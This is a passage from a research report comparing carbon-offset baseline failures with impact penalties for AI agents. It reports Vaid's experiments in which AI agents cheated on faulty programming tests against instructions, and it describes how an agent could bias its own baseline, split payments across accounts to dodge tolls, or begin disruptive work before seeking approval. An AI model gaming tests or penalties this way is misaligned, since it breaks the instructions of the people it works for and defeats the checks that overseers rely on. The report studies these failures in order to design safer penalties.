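| 0.9 | 19% | 12 − 1.9 = 10.1 | 10 |

The first assumption favours the reference treatment and the second favours the new one, even though the observed data are the same. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusion changes. They tested the method on simulated data, where it reduced harm while keeping outcomes fairly high. They also applied it to data from HIV patients.

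An outcome can be worse than the baseline without being a disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* therefore uses two reference values. The baseline value is how good the future would be, by human preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is how good it would be if the world followed a simple path unrelated to those preferences, without the benefits of earlier human effort. The closer an agent brings the value of the future to the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic its performance.

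Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that breaks a vase might lower the value to 99.9, while an agent that lowers it to 20 has destroyed 80% of the difference between the two. The definition is meant for theoretical work on AI risk. Using it to score a real agent would require estimating both values, which describe worlds that no one can observe once the agent is running.

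### When the agent supplies its own baseline

An agent that can predict the results of its actions could also predict what would have happened without them. Using that prediction as the baseline for its impact penalty would be convenient, but the agent would then be helping to set its own penalty.

Suppose an agent deletes a file, and the penalty is 5 times the chance that the file would otherwise have survived. If a scheduled clean-up had a 10% chance of deleting the file anyway, the penalty should be 4.5. But if the agent's model gives an estimate of 80% for that chance, the penalty is only 1. Once the file is gone, nobody can observe whether the clean-up would have deleted it.

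An honest mistake could produce this result. But if designers train the prediction model to increase the agent's reward, training will favour predictions that the damage would have happened anyway. The limit on bias in Kim and colleagues' method would not prevent this, because it loosens as the model's errors grow.

A safer design would train the prediction model separately, reward it only for accuracy, and prevent the agent from altering it. The designer could also block some of the agent's deletions at random and count how many of those files remain after the clean-up. If the clean-up removed 10% of them instead of the predicted 80%, the prediction would be clearly wrong.

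Random blocking measures averages, so it would not reveal the correlation that Li and colleagues have to assume. An agent that could choose the assumed value could make the same action look more or less harmful without contradicting any data. Someone else would need to set that value, preferably a cautious one.

### Whether developers train with impact penalties

Developers do not appear to train current language models with impact penalties like those in Sections 7 and 8, although they publish few details of the rewards they use. The closest published examples are training methods that base rewards on the results of tests like AppWorld's.

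Abrich describes three such methods from 2026. CANOPY gives a reward of 1 only if a run passes every test, so the agent loses the whole reward if the tests detect any side effect. Entropy-Preserving RL rewards the fraction of tests passed, so if a side effect makes a run fail one test out of six, the agent still receives five sixths of the reward. Under all three methods, a duplicate payment request that the tests miss does not reduce the reward. Abrich did not train a model to see whether it would learn to send duplicates, and suggests a side-effect penalty only as a possible addition to the reward.

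Researchers still train agents with explicit penalties in small simulated worlds. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a grid in which an agent could smash water vats on the way to its goal. In one version, a person was trapped in a vat on the shortest route. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past and freed the person 98.7% of the time. With a side-effect penalty alone, it usually left the vat intact, rescuing the person 0.3% of the time. Adding a reward for the other person's welfare raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

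## Which offset failures carry over to AI impact penalties

Baselines have failed, to different degrees, in all six types of carbon project covered by one large review. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. Their estimates cover 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued. They conclude that 812 million of these probably do not represent real reductions, which leaves roughly one tonne saved for every six credits.

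| Project type | Share of credits matched by real reductions | Over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68.3% | 1.5 |
| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | 4.0 |
| SF6 destruction | 16.4% | 6.1 |
| Cookstoves | 10.8% | 9.3 |
| Wind power in China | None found | No finite value |
| Improved forest management in the US | None found | No finite value |

The last two rows are less certain than they look. The studies found no statistically significant reduction, and Probst's team counted that as zero, but the studies could have missed a small real effect. Estimates for individual projects are also uncertain. Two research groups evaluated the same 26 forest projects and put the real share at 10.5% and 18.5%, and their results correlated only moderately (0.4).

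Later reviews also find heavy over-crediting. Swinfield and colleagues found an aggregate ratio of 10.7 for forest projects, which implies that about 9% of the credits were real. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi report in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (2025) that the most widely used programmes often overestimate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. Probst's team calls for fundamental reform of crediting, while Romm's considers the problems of many popular project types intractable. Lezak says in a news release from Oxford's Smith School, *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), that incremental changes will not solve these problems.

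Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these failures with AI impact penalties, so other researchers have not tested the comparison below. The closest work concerns insurance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging a toll for each action a software agent takes that affects the outside world. The toll is the risk of that action minus the risk of a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

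### Who gains from a worse baseline

Suppose a forest would lose 100 hectares this year if nobody intervened. A carbon project holds the loss to 80 hectares and earns one credit for each hectare below that baseline. In a separate case, an AI agent plans a road through the same forest, which would raise the loss to 160 hectares. The agent loses one point for each hectare of deviation from the baseline.

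| Baseline loss | Project's credits | Agent's penalty if all changes count | Agent's penalty if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hectares (correct) | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 160 hectares | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 hectares | 140 | 60 | 0 |

The seller gains a credit for every hectare of clearing added to the baseline, without limit, but the agent gains only until the baseline matches its plan. If the baseline includes more clearing than the plan, a measure that counts all changes penalises the agent for clearing too little, while under a measure that counts only losses the penalty stays the same.

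An agent doing useful work may prefer a baseline that predicts less loss. If the correct baseline is a loss of 100 hectares and the agent plans to cut this to 40 by fighting fires, a measure that counts all changes gives it a penalty of 60 under the correct baseline and zero under a baseline of 40. If only losses count, as in the penalty that Tong and colleagues used, the agent can gain only from a baseline that predicts more loss, as a carbon seller does.

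The agent's gain from moving the baseline is also limited, because the penalty can't fall below zero. The agent gains nothing unless its plans would otherwise incur a penalty, whereas a carbon seller can profit from an inflated baseline while doing nothing.

The future-tasks method (Section 8) reverses the incentive, because a worse default would reduce the agent's reward.

### Seven failures compared

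| Failure | Carbon case | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a hazard and being judged against it | Factories made extra HFC-23 | A driving agent's baseline is a crash | Partly |
| A fixed baseline goes stale | Kariba's ten-year forecast | The baseline world lacks changes that people now rely on | Yes |
| Outside changes affect the result | Projects in Brazil earned credits for a government crackdown | An agent takes a person's sushi | Yes, but as blame instead of credit |
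| Someone chooses a convenient measure or reference case | Forest developers chose among methodologies | Designers choose the measure and its weight | Partly |
| Selection | Owners of carbon-rich forests joined | Training keeps the policies that score best | Yes |
| Effects move outside what is measured | Loggers go to another forest | Damage occurs where the penalty doesn't apply | Yes |
| The regulator can't refuse | The UN board in Calel's game | A manager has to approve a half-finished job | Only if people can waive the penalty |

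### Creating a hazard

Refrigerant factories made extra waste gas because it was cheap to make and they were paid well to destroy it. The nearest AI case involves a badly designed task reward, not an impact penalty. In an early version of the Vase test, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt to earn points for rescuing it again (Section 7).

An impact penalty can remove this incentive. Suppose each rescue earns 50 points, and a stepwise penalty deducts λ points whenever the agent changes whether the vase will survive. The first rescue is worth 50 − λ. Putting the vase back and rescuing it again is worth 50 − 2λ, because the penalty applies twice. With λ between 25 and 50, the agent rescues the vase once and then leaves it alone. The UN scheme had no matching charge for making HFC-23.

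Chen's toll has a similar effect. It penalizes an agent for actions that add risk but doesn't reward actions that reduce it, so the agent can't gain by adding risk and then removing it. Carbon crediting, by contrast, pays for emissions reductions without charging for earlier increases.

The hazard can still weaken later penalties. Once an agent has started driving, its stepwise baseline includes a crash, which hides smaller kinds of damage (Section 8).

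### Fixed or updated baselines

A starting-state baseline starts to become outdated as soon as anything else changes. An inaction baseline accounts for outside events, but not for how people have responded to the agent. Suppose an agent replaced a hospital's paper records with electronic ones five years ago. If it had never acted, the staff would still use paper, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to bring paper back even though doctors now depend on the electronic records.

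Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent could end up in this position if it made the change before it took low impact into account, or if some other incentive outweighed the penalty at the time. The first case seems likely if designers add an impact penalty to an agent that is already at work.

Outside changes cause problems in both fields, but the agent's response is worse than the developer's. A forest developer with a forecast of heavy clearing can wait for the government to reduce clearing and then collect the credits. An agent penalised for other people's changes has to stop those changes to avoid the penalty, which is why the agent interfered in the sushi test.

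Updating the baseline reduces these errors but can let the party being judged move it. Suppose a landowner normally clears 100 hectares a year, and a scheme resets her baseline each year to what she cleared the year before. If she instead alternates between clearing 150 hectares and 100, she earns credits for 50 hectares every second year while clearing more forest than before. With a baseline fixed at 100 hectares, she would earn nothing.

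Designers of impact penalties face the same trade-off. An agent can't influence a baseline that was fixed in advance, but that baseline may become outdated as the world changes. Updating it keeps it relevant, but the agent's actions can affect the new baseline. Less frequent updates give the agent fewer chances to do this but leave more time for the baseline to become outdated.

The trade-off is less severe if the update depends only on what others do. Crop prices and new laws affect matched forests, but a single developer usually has little influence over those forests. Rerunning a simulation without the agent also captures outside events but still produces the hospital problem.

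Even an outside comparison group can be distorted. A forest project earns more if loggers move into its control forest (Section 6). Similarly, if a penalty compared file losses in an agent's office with those in another office, the agent could lower its penalty by deleting the other office's files. The designer would have to keep the agent away from the comparison group.

### Choosing the measure and selecting the policy

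An agent's designers usually choose how its impact is measured, and they want the agent to finish its task. Lindner and colleagues note that designers often lower the penalty weight until the agent behaves as desired. If the designers mainly check whether the task gets done, they will stop at the first weight that lets the agent finish it, whether or not that weight prevents damage. A forest developer does much the same when trying methodologies until one makes the project profitable.

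Chen tries to prevent baseline manipulation by writing the safe default into the insurance contract before anyone knows the toll, which is the difference in expected loss between the agent's action and the default. Suppose emailing a customer list to a supplier carries an expected loss of $1,000, and saving the email as a draft carries none. The toll is then $1,000. If the company running the agent could name a default with an expected loss of $900, such as sending the list to a less secure address, the toll would fall to $100 even though emailing the supplier would be just as risky.

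Selection is harder to prevent because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Probst and colleagues describe a study of 90 American forest projects whose land had been logged less than average for decades before enrolment, so the owners could earn credits without changing their management. Romm's team cites research on Chinese manufacturers, which found that adverse selection can persist even with essentially perfect emissions monitoring, because regulators don't know all of a firm's reasons for investing.

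Training can have the same effect. Suppose many policies each cause damage that deserves a penalty of 10 points. The baseline predictions contain random errors, so the calculated penalties follow a normal distribution around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The average penalty is correct, but training keeps the policy with the lowest one. On average, the lowest penalty will be about 6.9 among 10 policies and about 3.5 among 1,000. This happens even if no policy includes a plan to exploit the baseline.

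A wider search finds larger errors, and training can try far more policies than there are forests in a carbon market. However, a designer can retest the chosen policy with new predictions. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the policy's average penalty will return to about 10. The designer can also examine the policies that training rejected, whereas a carbon regulator rarely learns much about projects that never applied.

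A simulation with an exact baseline has no prediction errors for training to select. Training could still favour policies that cause damage that the measure does not count, as in the example of the chemical plant that releases a small mass of poison instead of a large mass of oxygen (Section 7).

### Effects outside the measurement

When a project stops logging in one forest, timber companies may cut trees in another. Romm and colleagues cite research in which estimates of this market leakage were typically above 70%. In a study of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, 29 claimed to have no leakage, and 28 others deducted a median of 6%. If the true figure for a project were 70%, an apparent saving of 100 tonnes would be a real saving of 30. With a 6% deduction, the project would receive 94 credits, about three times as many as it should.

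An agent can also move its effects to where a penalty doesn't apply. Chen proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't lower its total toll by splitting an action into smaller ones within one "boundary", meaning the accounts and period over which an insurer adds up the agent's exposure. Suppose the toll is the square of total payments in thousands of dollars. A single payment of $10,000 incurs a toll of 100. Ten payments of $1,000 incur tolls of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100, because each toll is the amount by which that payment raises the square of the running total.

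If the agent makes those ten payments from ten accounts with separate boundaries, each costs 1 and the total is only 10. Chen's proof does not cover this case. The paper recommends combining accounts under common control and preventing agents from avoiding tolls by acting through other agents. Carbon programmes that measure deforestation across a whole state use a similar remedy. Both remedies work only within the wider boundary, so clearing can still move to another country and an agent can still cause damage in a system that the insurer doesn't monitor.

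### When stopping costs more than finishing

In Calel's game, the UN board pays because the factory is already running and refusing would leave it polluting (Section 2). An impact penalty avoids this problem if the designer sets the formula in advance and no one can waive it later.

The problem returns when the agent can ask for permission halfway through. Suppose it starts moving a company's customer records to a new system and asks the manager whether to continue. Finishing would cause 10 hours of disruption, while going back would cause 100, so the manager approves, but would have refused if asked at the start. If the agent earns rewards for approved work, training could teach it to start before asking.

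Calel's game depends on the clean-up being easy and effective, and finishing the transfer is both. Requiring the agent to consult its designer when the penalty is high (Section 8) would work best if the agent had to ask before its first disruptive or irreversible step. Measuring disruption from the start of the job would also help, because approval halfway through would then not erase the earlier impact.

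### Whether current agents exploit loose scoring

The comparisons above concern incentives, which an agent might not act on. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports evidence that some current agents do exploit faulty scoring. In its experiments, AI agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected the wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to write code that simply matched the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

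Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid told single agents that the system would label their code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents in teams did not receive that message or any earlier work by teammates, and 4 of 68 cheated.

Seeing another agent cheat successfully had a larger effect. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

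With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record included an accepted cheat.

These results make it risky to assume that an agent will leave a loose baseline alone because its instructions tell it to, though they don't show that agents will manipulate baselines. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest code could never pass the faulty test, which may have made cheating more likely. Writing code to match a visible answer is also much easier than changing the world so that doing nothing becomes dangerous. But the agents weren't being trained on these tasks, and training that rewarded cheating could make it more common.

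### Which remedies carry over

Independent baselines should work at least as well for AI as for forests. Verra now has outside data providers measure deforestation, and an AI designer could have a separate team supply the default policy and the predictions. But if the company selling the agent chooses and pays that team, the team will have some of the same reasons to be lenient that carbon auditors have.

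A better baseline can also come too late. Probst's team reports that most HFC-23 plants never used the stricter waste ratio (Section 2), because they stopped issuing credits when demand fell. With AI, earlier scoring can affect later behaviour. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to see. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so restarting an agent may help when its scoring rules change.

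Comparing behaviour with and without the incentive is much easier for AI than for carbon offsets. The strongest evidence on HFC-23 under the UN scheme came from two factories that happened to run out of credits. An AI laboratory can arrange this comparison deliberately and repeat it thousands of times. It could train one group of agents with a stepwise penalty and another with an inaction penalty, using tasks that agents can complete with or without making inaction dangerous. If the first group made inaction dangerous more often, that would be evidence that the stepwise penalty encourages agents to worsen their own baselines.

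Observed controls are exact in a simulation, because a computer can rerun the same world without the agent. Researchers can't rerun a forest, but they can often find thousands of similar plots. A deployed agent may have few comparable cases, but a company with 100 similar offices could give the agent to 50 of them at random. If those offices lost an average of 12 files a week and the others lost 10, the agent would be responsible for about two lost files per office each week. Random assignment would also prevent the adverse selection that occurs when landowners choose whether to join an offset program.

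This comparison gives only an average, and it fails if all 100 offices share one database that the agent can change. An agent that manages a country's only electricity grid has no close comparison.

Cautious baselines need the most care when carried over from carbon offsets to AI. In the forest example, a regulator might lower the baseline from 100 cleared hectares to 80. An honest seller loses income but has no new reason to cause harm. If a designer uses the same baseline in an impact penalty, an agent that does nothing receives a penalty of 20, because other people still clear 100 hectares. This gives the agent an incentive to stop them from clearing their land.

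Keeping an accurate inaction baseline and raising the penalty's weight would be safer, because the agent would still receive no penalty for doing nothing. For carbon offsets, lowering the baseline is often easier to get right than discounting the credits (Section 6), so the better remedy for offsets can be the worse one for AI impact penalties.

Chen's method also avoids penalising inaction, but it does so differently, by defining the penalty as zero whenever the agent takes the safe default, whatever else happens in the world. This requires a default that is actually safe for each intended action. Saving a draft is a good substitute for sending an email, but an agent steering a car round a bend may have no comparably safe option.
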